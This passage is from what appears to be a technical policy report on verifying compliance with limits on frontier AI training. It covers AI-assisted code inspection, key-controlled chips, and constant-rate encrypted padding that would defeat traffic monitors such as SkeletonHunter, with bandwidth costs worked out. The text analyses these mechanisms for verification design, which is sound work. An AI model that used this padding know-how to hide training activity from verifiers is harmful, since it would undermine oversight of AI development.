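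*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for program code. An AI system would review a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, without revealing proprietary details. Scher points out that inspectors would have to confirm that every review took place and that nobody had fooled the AI system. A traffic device has the same weakness, because its result is worthless if the training traffic bypasses it.

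A device could also enforce the rule without reporting anything. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes chips that encrypt all the data they exchange and need keys to communicate. By controlling the keys, a regulator could limit how many chips work together. The regulator would know the maximum size of a job but not its actual size or layout. But a fault in such a device could stop permitted work, whereas a false alarm from a device that only reports would just lead to an investigation.

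### Sending at a constant rate

Dummy traffic that keeps every network card sending at a constant rate would defeat a tool like SkeletonHunter. The sender has to encrypt it so that an observer can't tell it from real traffic. The padding must also continue between jobs, or an observer could see when each job began and ended.

The amount of traffic that padding adds depends on the chosen rate. In the Llama run, a card sends 27.6 GB of real data in a 6.2-second step, an average of 4.5 GB/s. Padding to the card's full speed of 50 GB/s would raise the total to 310 GB per step, about 11 times as much.

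A lower rate uses less bandwidth but delays the bursts. At twice the average rate, the padding would equal the real traffic. The first exchange of parameters and the last exchange of gradients, which cannot overlap with computation, would take 0.27 seconds instead of 0.05. This would make each step about 3.5% longer and add almost two days to a 54-day run, not counting any delay to the pipeline transfers.

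SAKURAONE's ports also had plenty of spare capacity. Each can carry a nominal 100 GB/s in both directions combined. Even at peak traffic, padding to that rate would have multiplied job A's traffic by 4.4, and job B's by 5.3 on the six busier ports and 12.5 on the other two.

Hiding the parallel groups from flow records as well would take far more bandwidth. In the 1,024-accelerator example, each accelerator shares a rail with 127 others and sends about 9.6 GB of gradient data per step to its neighbour on the ring. To make all 127 destinations look alike, it would have to send 9.6 GB to each, or 1.2 TB in total. At full speed that would take about 25 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the real gradients.

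Padding adds much less traffic for inference under a bandwidth cap. A group of accelerators limited to 1 MB/s could send data at just under that rate all day and total less than 87 GB. The verifier could confirm that the group stayed under the cap but could not tell how busy the service was. Padding above the cap would make the verifier's job harder, because an inference cluster that padded its traffic to the level of a training cluster would set off the same alarm.

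### How secret configurations are

How much effort this protection deserves depends on how sensitive configurations are, and the evidence points both ways.

Meta and DeepSeek have published the group sizes for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and Konishi and colleagues give full splits for benchmark runs on 256, 512 and 768 GPUs. Those runs reached 38%, 41% and 36% of the GPUs' peak speed. The differences don't come from the split alone, because the number of GPUs also changed between runs. Still, they suggest that a competitor who learned a good split might save some tuning but would not train models dramatically more cheaply. Sarbakysh and Moskvin likewise argue that reports on traffic volumes and flows don't disclose sensitive company data, although they accept that the reports could leak some information about the models.

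Other developers prefer secrecy, including many of the cloud customers that Jiang and colleagues describe. LLMPrism recovers parallel groups from flows, which weakens the claim that flows are harmless. Traffic can leak to outsiders too, as Zhang and colleagues showed for NVLink.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that leaks could speed up AI development by revealing a competitor's advances, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster and take less care over safety. It adds that information about military and government systems is especially sensitive. It also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to give its agencies access to encrypted calls. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chip from being widely adopted, and a verification system that seemed to expose too much could meet the same resistance.

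The two sides are partly talking about different information. The sizes of the tensor and pipeline groups are fairly routine engineering choices, and many follow from the hardware. The number of accelerators and the size of the model reveal more about a developer's resources and plans. Timing also matters, because live traffic could alert a rival to a large training run months before the model's release, whereas Meta and DeepSeek published their configurations along with finished models. A verifier could reduce that risk by accepting delayed reports, but a report that arrived after the run ended would be too late to stop a violation.
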